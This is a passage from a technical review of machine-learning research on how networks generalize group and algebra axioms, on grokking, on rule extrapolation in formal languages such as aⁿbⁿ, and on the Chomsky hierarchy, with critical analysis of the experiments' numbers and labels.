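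The semigroup might instead have suited the model's identity strategy, since a semigroup can have an identity but doesn't need one. Even without a true identity, the strategy could work for an operation that always returns one of its two inputs. When the operation returns the larger number, promoting both letters in the question means the right answer is always promoted. Smaller numbers also look more like identities because they leave more of the other numbers unchanged, so suppressing the letter that looks more like an identity would tend to leave the larger number. This is an inference from the mechanisms that Todd and colleagues found in groups, and they did not test it on semigroups.

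The 60% score does not rule out associativity either. Each test sequence for associative composition was designed to contain a minimal set of facts that would permit it, whereas a long list of facts about a semigroup may allow several ways to reach the same answer. But accuracy on the associativity test fell as prompts got longer, which makes this explanation less likely.

Running the five strategy programs on the semigroup questions would narrow down the possible explanations, especially alongside a program that always gives the most common answer. Todd and colleagues have published their data-generating code, so other researchers can check how the semigroup was built. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence that the model can use associativity alone.

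### Near zero on magmas

A score near zero seems worse than random guessing. The magma had at most 16 elements because only 16 letters were available, so a random guess among them would be right at least 6.25% of the time. If the magma had eight elements, a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

If the model wrongly rules out answers that have already appeared in the same row or column, that mistake can't explain an expected score below 1/n in a completely random magma with n elements, because every element is an equally good guess.

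Cancellation could cause a score below 1/n in two ways. First, the magma may not have been completely random. If a few answers were unusually common, cancellation would eliminate the ones most likely to be right. Second, cancellation may sometimes eliminate every candidate, causing the model to answer with a letter from outside the magma. In a random eight-element magma, the other products in the question's row and column include all eight elements about 19% of the time, which alone would lower the score only to about 10%.

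The near-zero result is therefore hard to interpret without the magma's size and a breakdown of the errors. If the magma had 16 elements, a score described as near zero might not be far below the 6.25% ceiling. If it had eight, something in the model's strategy or the choice of magma must have made the model do worse than random guessing.

### Follow-up work

*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) looks for evidence of abstract notions, such as commutativity and subgroups (smaller groups contained in a larger one), in networks trained to predict a single group's operation. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (2026) goes beyond groups, but its training and test questions come from the same table. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) compares how networks learn algebras with different properties.

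There seems to be no published replication that trains a model on groups and then tests it on weaker structures. Loops and monoids would be the most useful structures to add, because each can drop just one of the three properties. Testing on loops would also help show whether false identities cause the errors on quasigroups. If zy = z for even one z in a loop, then y is the identity, as in a group. A model misled only by false identities should therefore do much better on loops than on other quasigroups.

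## Does more structure make a task easier to learn?

A model trained on groups may fail on a weaker structure only because that structure is hard for any network to learn, so experimenters compare it with a network trained on the weaker structure from scratch. In the main experiment on whether structure makes learning easier, networks learned some operations with a missing axiom fastest, and they learned operations with none of the three axioms about as fast as operations with all of them. This is surprising because axioms let a learner work out some answers from others, which might be expected to make learning easier.

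### A multiplication rule in eight numbers

In *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau study algebras in a narrower sense than the one used so far. The elements of these algebras can be added and scaled as well as multiplied, and multiplication distributes over addition, so u · (v + w) = u · v + u · w.

Their opening example is the complex numbers modulo 7. Each element has the form a + bi, where a and b are numbers from 0 to 6, so there are 49 elements and 2,401 products. The square of i is −1, which is 6 modulo 7. For instance, (2 + 3i)(4 + 5i) = 8 + 22i + 15 × 6 = 98 + 22i, which is i modulo 7. Because multiplication distributes over addition, four products determine all the others:

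| Product | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 · 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 · i | 0 | 1 |
| i · 1 | 0 | 1 |
| i · i | 6 | 0 |

These eight coefficients form the structure tensor. Its entry Cᵢⱼₖ is the amount of basis element k in the product of basis elements i and j, where the basis elements here are 1 and i. Any eight numbers from 0 to 6 define an algebra, so there are 7⁸ = 5,764,801 possible tensors. The axioms become equations that a computer can check:

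- Associativity: Σₖ CᵢⱼₖCₖₗₘ = Σₖ CᵢₖₘCⱼₗₖ for all i, j, l and m.
- Commutativity: Cᵢⱼₖ = Cⱼᵢₖ for all i, j and k.
- Unit, meaning a two-sided identity for multiplication: there are numbers λᵢ for which Σᵢ λᵢCᵢⱼₖ and Σᵢ λᵢCⱼᵢₖ both equal 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise.

Groups fit the same scheme if each group element is treated as a basis element. Cᵢⱼₖ is then 1 when elements i and j combine to give element k, and 0 otherwise. For example, addition modulo 5 becomes a 5 × 5 × 5 cube containing 25 ones. The Jacobson–Matthews method uses the same kind of cube for Latin squares.

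However, multiplication in a 49-element algebra is never a group or even a quasigroup, because zero times anything is zero. The experiment therefore covers monoids, semigroups and magmas, but not loops. Its magmas are also far more regular than random ones. A solver that knows the operation distributes over addition can calculate all 2,401 products from the four in the table. Even 20% of the products, or 480, are almost always enough for this, so the highest achievable accuracy is close to 100% whichever axioms hold.

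### Which algebras networks learned fastest

Notsawo and colleagues gave each of the 49 elements its own symbol and trained networks to choose the right product from all 49. They looked for grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. They measured the delay as the number of training steps between reaching 99% accuracy on the training products and reaching 99% on the held-out ones.

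Changing one basis product of the complex numbers modulo 7 could greatly lengthen or shorten this delay. Any new value for i · i preserves commutativity, associativity and the unit. Changing 1 · 1 removes associativity and the unit, while changing 1 · i or i · 1 alone removes all three properties. Learning is sensitive to the multiplication rule, but these results don't identify an axiom as the cause.

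For a more systematic comparison, they sorted all 5,764,801 tensors by the three properties and drew ten from each non-empty category. They varied the share of products used for training from 20% to 90% in 10-point steps and ran each combination twice. Their main results come from simple feed-forward networks.

| Properties | Number of tensors in the paper | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Associative, commutative, no unit | 1,741 | Fastest |
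| Associative only | 96 | Second fastest |
| Associative, commutative, unit | 996 | Slower |
| Commutative only | 114,912 | Slower |
| None of the three | 5,647,056 | Slower |
| Any other combination | 0 | Not applicable |

The three slower categories were almost indistinguishable. Networks memorized the products without generalizing when they had little training data, but with more data they generalized after a delay, which shrank as the share of data used for training grew.

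The empty categories limit what the experiment can isolate. Suppose a two-dimensional algebra has a unit u, and x is an element that isn't a multiple of u. Then u · u, u · x and x · u are already fixed, and only x · x is free. Every element is a combination of u and x, and it follows that multiplication is both commutative and associative. No one can remove either property from such an algebra while keeping the unit. Five pairs of categories differ in exactly one property:

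- Associativity, in commutative algebras without a unit: networks learned the associative ones faster.
- Associativity, in non-commutative algebras without a unit: they again learned the associative ones faster.
- Commutativity, in associative algebras without a unit: they learned the commutative ones faster.
- Commutativity, in non-associative algebras without a unit: there was almost no difference.
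- A unit, in associative and commutative algebras: they learned those labelled as having no unit faster.

Non-commutative associative algebras with a unit first appear in three dimensions. Notsawo and colleagues tested two larger examples, the 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3 and the upper triangular 2 × 2 matrices modulo 5. Generalization was delayed on both. But they have 81 and 125 elements, so comparing them with the 49-element algebras would mix the effect of the axioms with the effect of size.

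### Is the missing unit really what helps?

The comparison involving the unit is unreliable because the published counts can't be right. A unit can be any of the 48 non-zero elements, and x · x can then be any of the 49 elements, so 48 × 49 = 2,352 tensors have a unit, not 996. The "no unit" category must include 1,356 algebras that do have one, leaving 385 that don't. One mislabelled algebra has basis elements p and q, with p · p = 6q, q · q = 6p and p · q = q · p = p + q. Its unit is p + q, since (p + q) · p = 6q + p + q = p + 7q, which is p modulo 7.

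If the ten algebras came from the published category, about eight probably had a unit. Every two-dimensional algebra modulo 7 with a unit is a relabelled copy of one of three, in which i · i is 6, 1 or 0. Most of the algebras in the supposedly different categories were therefore copies of the same three tasks.

Correct labels would not solve the problem, because the 385 algebras that truly lack a unit are simpler in another way. In one of them, every product is zero. In the other 384, the product depends only on a single number from 0 to 6 computed from each factor. For example, the rule (a + bi) · (c + di) = ac ignores b and d. A network that learns which elements behave alike has only 49 pairs of inputs to distinguish instead of 2,401, and only seven possible outputs.

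The 96 algebras that are only associative have a similar shortcut. The product is one factor multiplied by a number determined by the other, so there are only 343 different questions. All 96 are copies of two algebras that are mirror images of each other, so the ten samples represent at most two distinct tasks.

If the ten algebras in the fastest category truly lacked a unit, repetition alone could explain why networks learned these two categories fastest, and in that order. If the researchers drew them from the published category, repetition would apply to only about two of the ten, and the category's lead would be harder to explain. Either way, the evidence that associativity helps is weak, because each comparison involves a category with repetitive products or doubtful labels. The near-tie among the other three categories is less affected by these problems, and it suggests that having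 all three properties gave networks little advantage over having none, at least for these small algebras.

### The explanation through matrices

Notsawo and colleagues use matrix representations to explain their results. A representation assigns a square matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. For the complex numbers modulo 7, a + bi can be represented by the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (b, a). The matrix for 2 + 3i has rows (2, 4) and (3, 2), and the matrix for 4 + 5i has rows (4, 2) and (5, 4). Multiplying them gives the matrix with rows (0, 6) and (1, 0), which represents i, the product of the two numbers modulo 7.

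Matrices R₁ and R₂ for the two basis elements define a representation if RᵢRⱼ = Σₖ CᵢⱼₖRₖ for every i and j. If the algebra has a unit, λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ must also equal the identity matrix. Notsawo and colleagues argue that this extra equation slows learning by ruling out many solutions. They also argue that commutativity makes learning easier by reducing the number of equations from four to three.

Neither argument is fully convincing. One of the extra solutions without a unit assigns the zero matrix to every element, so it can't distinguish between answers. Commutativity doesn't clearly remove an equation, because R₁R₂ and R₂R₁ can differ for arbitrary matrices and both must still be set to the right value.

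Non-associative algebras are a bigger problem for the idea that networks need to find a different matrix for each element. Matrix multiplication is associative, so no representation of a non-associative algebra can provide such matrices. Networks still learned these algebras about as fast as associative algebras with a unit.

The evidence from inside the networks is less specific than the explanation. For the complex numbers modulo 7, Notsawo and colleagues tested whether a formula linear in each factor's internal vector could predict the product's vector. The fit was poor at first but improved sharply when the network began to generalize, which suggests that the network had learned something like the algebra's multiplication. But such a formula can also describe non-associative multiplication, so the result doesn't show that the network used matrices.

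*From Groups to Rings* provides causal evidence for a related idea, that networks use the parts into which an algebra naturally splits. If i · i = 1 instead of 6, for example, a + bi can be replaced by the pair (a + b, a − b), and each half can be multiplied separately modulo 7. The paper covers 11 commutative algebras. Its experiments transplanted the internal activity associated with one part from one question to another, and the answers changed as predicted at least 97% of the time. The networks' errors also tended to stay within one part.

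Checking whether an operation has a matrix representation would do little to predict how hard it is to learn, because every finite semigroup has a representation with a different matrix for each element. One can add an identity if necessary, then represent each element by a matrix of zeros and ones that records its effect on every element. For finite structures, such a representation therefore exists exactly when the operation is associative.

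The size of the representation is a more promising predictor. Over the complex numbers, multiplication based on a cyclic group of 24 elements splits into 24 multiplications of single numbers. For S₄, the group of all 24 rearrangements of four objects, it splits into multiplications of square matrices of sizes 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Multiplying these in the usual way takes 1 + 1 + 8 + 27 + 27 = 64 multiplications. *Differentiable Algebra Discovery Accelerates Grokking via a Non-Fourier Mechanism* reduces this to at most 55, still more than twice the number for the cyclic group. If the number of multiplications predicts training time, networks should learn the cyclic group faster than S₄, even though both groups have 24 elements and satisfy the same group axioms.

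Infinite groups are harder to compare fairly because an experimenter has to cut them off somewhere. If the integers stop at −10 and 10, for instance, 110 of the 441 possible sums fall outside the range. A network then has fewer examples per element than it would for a cyclic group of 21 elements, so it might learn more slowly only because of the missing data.

### Rank and sparsity

Notsawo and colleagues also compared tensors by rank, which can be found by arranging the eight coefficients in two rows, one for each coordinate of the answer. For the complex numbers modulo 7, the rows are (1, 0, 0, 6) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. If the rank is 1, every product is a multiple of the same element, so there are only seven possible answers.

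Networks took longer to generalize and had a higher test loss when the rank was higher. This also held when the researchers arranged the coefficients by the left or right factor instead. This fits the idea that repetition makes learning easier. The 385 algebras that lack a unit and the 96 that are only associative all have a rank of 1 or less in at least one of these arrangements, whereas algebras with a unit have rank 2 in all of them.

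The paper's statements about sparsity seem to conflict. According to the results section, learning time and test loss increase with sparsity, s, but according to the conclusion, sparsity often speeds up generalization. The main text doesn't define s, but the two statements agree if s is the number of non-zero coefficients, so that a higher s means a less sparse tensor. This is almost certainly the intended meaning, because the plotted values of s go up to 8. If s counted zeros, a value of 8 would mean that every product was zero, which would be the easiest task.

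Even then, sparsity itself probably doesn't cause the difference. The number of non-zero coefficients depends on the basis. The complex numbers modulo 7 have four non-zero coefficients with the basis 1 and i, but five with the basis 1 and 1 + i. Notsawo and colleagues suggest that the basis matters because networks receive the raw coordinates. In their set-up, however, each element is a separate symbol with its own trainable vector, so changing the basis only changes which symbol stands for which element. That shouldn't affect learning on average. Sparse tensors may instead be easier because they tend to have lower rank. For example, a tensor with one non-zero coefficient has rank 1.

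### Do networks represent the axioms they could use?

An axiom can make learning easier only if the network uses it. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, by Kvinge and colleagues, looks for signs of such use in feed-forward networks and Transformers, each trained on one group. These included cyclic groups with 64 to 512 elements, dihedral groups, and the groups of all rearrangements of four, five or six objects. Each symbol kept the same meaning throughout, unlike in Todd and colleagues' experiments.

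For commutativity, the researchers measured how often a network gave the same answer to "xy" and "yx", whether or not it was right. They compared this with its consistency on other pairs of questions that had the same correct answer. Early in training, consistency fell less on swapped questions than on the other pairs, and it recovered sooner. The network's internal vectors for swapped questions were also more alike. Both results suggest that the networks treated swapped questions as related beyond having the same answer.

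The effect was weak when Kvinge and colleagues removed every training question containing a particular element. On questions about that element, swapping the two elements left the networks' answers unchanged more often than the 1% expected from independent guesses in a 100-element group, but the rate of agreement never recovered after its initial fall. The researchers conclude that the networks learned some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

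The networks showed no sign of treating the identity as special. Accuracy on questions involving the identity rose in step with overall accuracy, and no network could reliably combine the identity with an element it had never seen in training. That test is very demanding, since a network has had no chance to learn what an unseen symbol means or when to give it as an answer. Knowing the identity rule also helps little during training, because in a 100-element group the identity appears in only 199 of the 10,000 questions, whereas commutativity applies to all of them.

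Todd and colleagues' model, by contrast, had a clear mechanism for recognizing the identity. The difference may arise because its symbols changed meaning, which prevented it from memorizing the answers and made general rules more useful. A network that has learned a fixed table without using the identity might perform almost as well on a new task that lacked one, so results about missing axioms may not carry over between the two kinds of training.

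Evidence for subgroups was stronger but inconsistent. Kvinge and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the networks' internal activity to detect whether both elements in a question belonged to a given subgroup. These classifiers usually did much better than ones trained to detect random sets of the same size. In some runs, though, they performed close to chance even when the network was highly accurate. Among Transformers trained on the rearrangements of five objects, the classifiers could detect the subgroup in those that took more than 100 passes through the data to learn the task, but not in those that took 20 to 50.

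### When the choice of training examples matters more

Whether a model generalizes can also depend on which examples are held out. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, studied kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. They trained one on addition modulo 61, holding out only the 61 sums of the form a + a. Its accuracy on those sums was 0%. When they moved one randomly chosen training example to the test set, accuracy rose to 98%. With another type of kernel, accuracy reached 62% after they moved 100 examples and 91% after 200.

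Tomàs and colleagues trace the failure to a symmetry in the training set. The set contained both a + b and b + a for every pair of different numbers, and every held-out sum had the form a + a, so swapping the two numbers in every example left the training set unchanged. Removing a + b without b + a broke this symmetry, but when they removed both, the symmetry remained and accuracy stayed near zero, however many such pairs they removed.

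Swapping the inputs preserves the answer only if the operation is commutative. Holding out the same 61 questions could therefore make addition harder to learn without having the same effect on a non-commutative operation, so the operation with fewer axioms would look easier to learn. Random splits usually avoid this symmetry, and repeating the experiment with several of them would show how much the result depends on the choice of examples.

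## When one rule of a formal language is broken, do models keep the others?

Mészáros and colleagues tested five kinds of network on six languages, using prompts such as "bbaab" that already break one rule. Most networks kept the unbroken rule more often than random typing would, at least on some languages, but none was best on all six. The Transformer led on three of the four more complex languages and came last on the two simplest. High scores can be misleading, because a model can pass some of the tests by doing nothing or by ignoring the error in the prompt.

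### Restoring the count

The design comes from an earlier experiment, in which Reizinger and colleagues trained a Transformer on aⁿbⁿ and tested it on all 256 strings of eight a's and b's. Five of these, from aaaaaaaa to aaaabbbb, can be completed into a string of the language. The other 251 can't, usually because an a follows a b. On those, the model passes if the completed string has equal numbers of a's and b's.

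Averaged over 20 training runs, the model with only ordinary training passed 43.7% of the time. Extra training on bad continuations lowered the pass rate to 0%, and extra training on good ones raised it to 83%, with almost the same test loss. Ordinary training doesn't reward the skill, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the preferences that come from a network's design and training method rather than its data.

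They set the chance level at zero, the score of an untrained network. But a model that always stops immediately would pass 27.5% of the time, because 69 of the 251 prompts are already balanced. Another 89 have too many a's and can be fixed by adding b's. The remaining 93, such as "bbaab", need an a after a b, which never occurs in the training strings. A model that counts perfectly but never writes an a after a b would pass on 158 prompts, or 62.9%. The best of the 20 runs scored exactly 62.9%. This may be a coincidence, but it is the score we would expect if the network had learned to count and still kept to the order in what it wrote.

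### Six languages and five networks

Mészáros and colleagues extended the test to these languages:

| Language | Chomsky level | Rule to keep | Rule that the prompt breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings such as baba | Regular | Even number of a's | Starts with b |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | Regular | Even number of a's | b's before a's |
| aⁿbⁿ | Context-free | As many a's as b's | a's before b's |
| Nested brackets, such as ([]()) | Context-free | Square brackets pair up and nest | Parentheses pair up and nest |
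| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Context-sensitive | Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's |
| Crossing brackets, such as ([)] | Context-sensitive | Square brackets pair up | Parentheses pair up |

The simplest network was a linear model, which predicts the next symbol from a weighted sum. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. The xLSTM, a recent extension, stores its memory in matrices. Mamba also updates a fixed-size memory, but selects which information to keep. A Transformer can access every earlier symbol at each step.

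The researchers trained each network with five random seeds. The table shows how often, on average, the finished string obeyed the rule to keep, with the score for intact prompts in parentheses. "Chance" means picking each next symbol at random, with all symbols, including the end marker, equally likely.

| Language | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
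| Strings such as baba | 50% (50%) | 50% (50%) | 86% (93%) | 68% (74%) | 59% (63%) | 45% (39%) |
| bⁿa²ᵐ | 50% (47%) | 51% (42%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (83%) | 96% (90%) | 7% (16%) |
| aⁿbⁿ | 15% (11%) | 28% (20%) | 38% (100%) | 44% (100%) | 30% (100%) | 66% (100%) |
| Nested brackets | 13% (13%) | 0% (0%) | 54% (96%) | 69% (71%) | 64% (70%) | 98% (97%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.3% (2%) | 0% (0%) | 7% (100%) | 12% (100%) | 10% (100%) | 19% (100%) |
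| Crossing brackets | 13% (13%) | 0% (0%) | 100% (98%) | 77% (79%) | 68% (75%) | 98% (100%) |

These are the highest accuracies each run reached during training, not the final ones. Mészáros and colleagues chose the peak because a tiny change in test loss can come with a large change in behaviour on broken prompts. But this favours networks whose accuracy fluctuates, and the peak can only be found by testing on the broken prompts. Reporting peak accuracy may partly explain why the Transformer reached 66% on aⁿbⁿ, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment, which used the same prompts. The later Transformer also had seven layers instead of five.

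### The regular languages

The LSTM did best on the regular languages, tying with the xLSTM on bⁿa²ᵐ. The Transformer failed on these languages even with intact prompts, so its low scores don't show that a broken rule disrupted it. On the first language, it scored 39% on intact prompts, while random typing scores 50%, so its 45% on broken prompts is little evidence about transfer. The standard deviation across its runs was 46 percentage points, so some runs must have scored very high and others close to zero.

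Mészáros and colleagues suspect that the obstacle is parity (whether a number is odd or even), which other researchers had already found difficult for Transformers. Making the Transformer larger didn't help. The problem didn't show in the test loss, which was 0.277 for the Transformer and 0.276 for the LSTM. A likely reason is that once a string has begun with b, either letter can always come next, and an odd number of a's rules out only the end marker. Misplacing one end marker in a string of up to 256 symbols adds little to the average loss.

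The way the networks produced answers may have hurt their performance. In the main results, each network always wrote the most likely next symbol. If most training strings were long, the end marker would rarely be the most likely symbol after only eight letters, so a network would keep writing and have to get the parity right hundreds of symbols later. When each network instead drew symbols at random according to its probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best overall, so the ranking depends partly on how symbols are chosen.

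### Mild and severe damage

Among the more complex languages, networks scored highest on those made of brackets. An intact prompt begins with "([" and a broken one with ")[", and both continue with six symbols that already pair up. To keep the rule about square brackets, a network can ignore the stray parenthesis and only has to write "]", as it would in any training string. Consistent with this, the Transformer did about as well on broken nested prompts as on intact ones. It led on all the more complex languages except crossing brackets, where the LSTM scored slightly higher.

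The counting languages are a harder test, because many prompts require letters in an order that never occurs in training. Every network except the linear model was perfect on intact prompts, but all did much worse on broken ones. Mamba's 30% on aⁿbⁿ is barely better than the score for stopping at once. The linear model beats chance because it stops at once. The Transformer scored 22 points higher than the xLSTM, but with five runs each and standard deviations of 16 and 25 points, the difference could be luck.

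The perfect scores on intact prompts are also weaker evidence than they look. They rest on only five prompts for aⁿbⁿ and four for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The training sets contained every string of these languages up to the maximum length (128 for aⁿbⁿ and 85 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ), so a network could have passed by memorizing them.

Mészáros and colleagues attribute the Transformer's drop from 66% on aⁿbⁿ to 19% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ to three counts being harder to match than two. Differences between the prompts could also explain the drop. Suppose a network counts perfectly but never writes a letter that belongs before one already in the string. It could balance 62.9% of the broken aⁿbⁿ prompts, but only 42 of the 239 broken aⁿbⁿcⁿ prompts, or 17.6%. The Transformer's averages are just above these two limits. It may therefore have counted about equally well in both languages while mostly keeping to the order it had learned.

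If the averages cover all the prompts, the model can't always have followed that order, because at least one run in each language must have exceeded the limit. But the researchers scored only answers that reached an end marker, which might have raised the averages. Separate scores for the prompts that need an earlier letter would show whether the model always followed the order.

The researchers also gave a short version of the test to 14 people, who saw three examples from a language and then completed unfinished strings. The participants balanced the letters 42% of the time for aⁿbⁿ and produced an even number of a's 65% of the time for the first regular language. Both figures are below the best network's, but the researchers present them only as a rough guide. The low scores suggest that even for people, keeping the count isn't the obvious response to a broken string.

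### Which rule counts as the other one?

Whether a model appears to keep the other rules also depends on how the experimenter divides the language into rules. The strings aⁿbⁿ can be described as the strings of even length whose first half contains only a's and whose second half contains only b's. A model could then continue "bbaab" with five b's and obey the rule about the second half. The same answer fails under the original rules because the full string has two a's and eight b's.

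*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) raises this problem for OOD tests in general. It draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, in which a finite record of someone's behaviour never settles which rule they were following. The paper concludes that we shouldn't expect finite training data to give a model one particular rule. It also warns that success on an OOD test may show only robustness to a small shift, which is a fair concern about the bracket prompts.

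### Preferring the simplest theory

If the training data can't decide between descriptions, something else has to. Mészáros and colleagues propose that a rational model would favour the simplest theories consistent with its training data. They adapt an idea from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s proposed predicting a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for the weight of a string x:

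M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A program three bits shorter therefore counts eight times as much. The probability that the next symbol is s is M(xs)/M(x), where xs is x followed by s.

Solomonoff's method works on a single sequence, so training data and prompt would have to be joined together. Mészáros and colleagues separate them. They also define each theory pᵢ by the probabilities it gives for the next symbol after any prompt, including prompts that the theory itself would never generate. This is necessary because the usual way to find such a probability is to divide by the probability of the prompt, which is zero here. With training data D, their ideal prediction is:

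P(s | prompt, D) = Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ(s | prompt), where wᵢ is proportional to 2^(−K(pᵢ)) · pᵢ(D).

K(pᵢ) is the theory's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose there are only two theories, which fit the training strings equally well and need 20 and 23 bits. After "bbaab", the shorter one adds an a and the longer one stops. The ideal model would then add an a with probability 8/9. More training strings would never change this probability, because both theories fit them equally well. In Solomonoff's original setting, however, the predictions converge on the truth whatever the starting weights.

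The account explains how a model could have a definite answer to a prompt whose completion training didn't determine, but not why the completed string would have equal numbers of a's and b's. One program for completing aⁿbⁿ is "while there are more a's than b's, write b". Another is "write whichever letter is lacking until the counts match". Both work on every intact prompt, but the first is shorter in most programming languages, and it adds nothing to "bbaab", which needs another a. The first program would pass on exactly the 158 prompts that don't need an a after a b. A preference for simplicity might therefore explain both why the Transformer matches the counts at all and why its scores are close to that limit.

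This is hard to check because program length depends on the programming language and no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. As a practical substitute, an undated research note, *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language*, proposes sampling many correct aⁿbⁿ programs in a very simple language and testing whether the shorter ones keep a rule more often on broken prompts. The next step would be to weight the programs by length and compare their combined predictions with a trained Transformer's. The note gives no results.

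### The order in which networks learn the rules

To look for evidence that real networks prefer simplicity, Mészáros and colleagues tracked one Transformer as it learned aⁿbⁿ. At intervals, they calculated the probability it gave to each string of eight letters. Only aaaabbbb obeys both the ordering rule and the counting rule. Eight other strings obey only the ordering rule, 69 only the counting rule, and 178 neither.

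Before training, the probabilities were roughly even. The network then shifted probability towards the ordered strings, and only later concentrated it on aaaabbbb. The paper argues that the network learned the ordering rule first because that rule is simpler to generate. The LSTM followed the same sequence, with a shorter gap between the two stages. Mamba favoured ordered strings before any training, so its preference can't have come from learning the easier rule first.

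A less ambitious explanation for the sequence is that the network gets far more practice at ordering. The ordering rule applies to every symbol in the second half of a training string, while the exact count matters only for when the b's stop. Separating the two explanations would require a language in which the simpler rule comes up less often. Since the prompts break the ordering rule, learning it early doesn't explain why a network would keep the count afterwards.

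### Research since 2024

Later experiments support a preference for simplicity, though their prompts break no rule. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained Transformers on a mixture of two kinds of random sequence. In one, the next symbol depended only on the current symbol, and in the other it depended on the last three. The second kind can reproduce the first exactly, but when the prompt contained the simpler kind, the network based its prediction on the current symbol alone. They also gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", and it consistently followed the first.

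Deora and colleagues explain this in Bayesian terms. A flexible theory spreads its probability over more possible sequences, so it assigns less to the one that appeared. This doesn't explain why a network would favor one of two theories of aⁿbⁿ that assign the same probabilities to every training string. That requires a preference that exists before training, as in the account by Mészáros and colleagues.

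Theorists disagree about whether large language models resemble Solomonoff's method. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* argues that they do, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) guarantees that Solomonoff's method itself predicts well once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program generating it. The guarantee covers only sequences that continue under the same program, so it doesn't extend to a prompt the program could never have produced.

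Other experiments test whether networks can apply a rule beyond the cases they have seen. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small Transformers on a pattern governed by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Gray withheld the right answer for one combination of inputs. Changing any single input reverses the answer, so the most similar examples all had the opposite answer, but the Transformers could still infer the missing case. XOR is parity over a few inputs, so the trouble with the regular languages may come from tracking parity over a long string rather than from parity itself.

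Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing a graded family of languages. They tested 18 open language models of up to 13 billion parameters on a context-free grammar, a set of replacement rules such as "replace this symbol with 9 8 7 or with 8 7". A model learned the grammar by updating its weights or from examples in the prompt. The researchers then changed one to five of the rules, adding each change to the earlier ones. At each step, they measured how reliably the model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with one small error.

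Both learning methods did well only on the nearest grammar, which had one rule changed. But the model received no information about the changes, and a string that follows the new rules may break the old ones. A model that had learned the original grammar well should assign such strings low probability. The result therefore shows how quickly old knowledge stops helping, but not whether the models still applied the unchanged rules.

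There seems to be no independent replication of the six-language experiment, although researchers have applied the idea to chess, as in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). A useful variation would be to make the training data more diverse. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on rules in which each symbol plays a role, then reversed the roles in the test. When each symbol had always played the same role in training, models with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed, while those with larger vocabularies succeeded. aⁿbⁿ has only two letters, and a always comes first. Training on many pairs of letters, with either one first, would show whether a network can then count without depending on the order.

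## Does the Chomsky hierarchy predict where generalization stops?

The Chomsky hierarchy predicts fairly well where some networks stop generalizing. In the largest test, simple recurrent networks and versions with an added stack or tape mostly succeeded on tasks up to the level their memory allows, and failed above it. Transformers did not follow the ranking: they failed on parity, which is among the lowest tasks in the hierarchy, but one Transformer did well on a sorting task near the top. Rankings based on what a Transformer can compute have predicted its failures much better.

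### The memory each level needs

The machines that define the levels of the Chomsky hierarchy all have a control unit with a fixed number of states, but they differ in what other memory they have.

| Level | Extra memory | Example task | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | None | Parity: is the number of b's even? | Switch between two states, "even" and "odd", at every b |
| Context-free | A stack, with only the top item accessible | Reverse a string: aabba becomes abbaa | Stack up the letters, then take them off |
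| Context-sensitive | A tape whose length depends on the input's | Duplicate a string: abaab becomes abaababaab | Write the string on the tape and read it twice |
| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited tape | Recognize programs that eventually stop | Run the program and accept if it stops |

A stack returns letters in reverse order, so it suits reversal but not duplication. Some tasks need only counters, a weaker kind of memory than a stack that can store any letters. These counting tasks occur at more than one level of the hierarchy. For example, aⁿbⁿcⁿ is context-sensitive, but a machine can recognize it by counting.

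These differences matter only if strings can grow without limit, because a machine with enough states could store the answer for every string up to a fixed length. Researchers therefore test length generalization by training a network on short strings and testing it on longer ones. The rule stays the same, but the test strings had zero probability in training. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) treats length as one possible way to order inputs, so a network that handles longer strings might still fail on, say, more deeply nested ones.

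### Fifteen tasks and five kinds of network

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues ran the founding experiment in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, four of them regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive. Training strings had 1 to 40 symbols, and test strings had 41 to 500. A network's score was the share of output symbols it got right, averaged over the unseen lengths. A network passed if its best run scored at least 90%.

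The simplest network was a plain recurrent neural network (RNN), an older relative of the LSTM. The others were an LSTM, an RNN with a stack, an RNN with a tape, and a Transformer. The table shows the best scores on nine of the tasks. Random guessing scores 20% on the two arithmetic tasks and sorting, and 50% on the rest.

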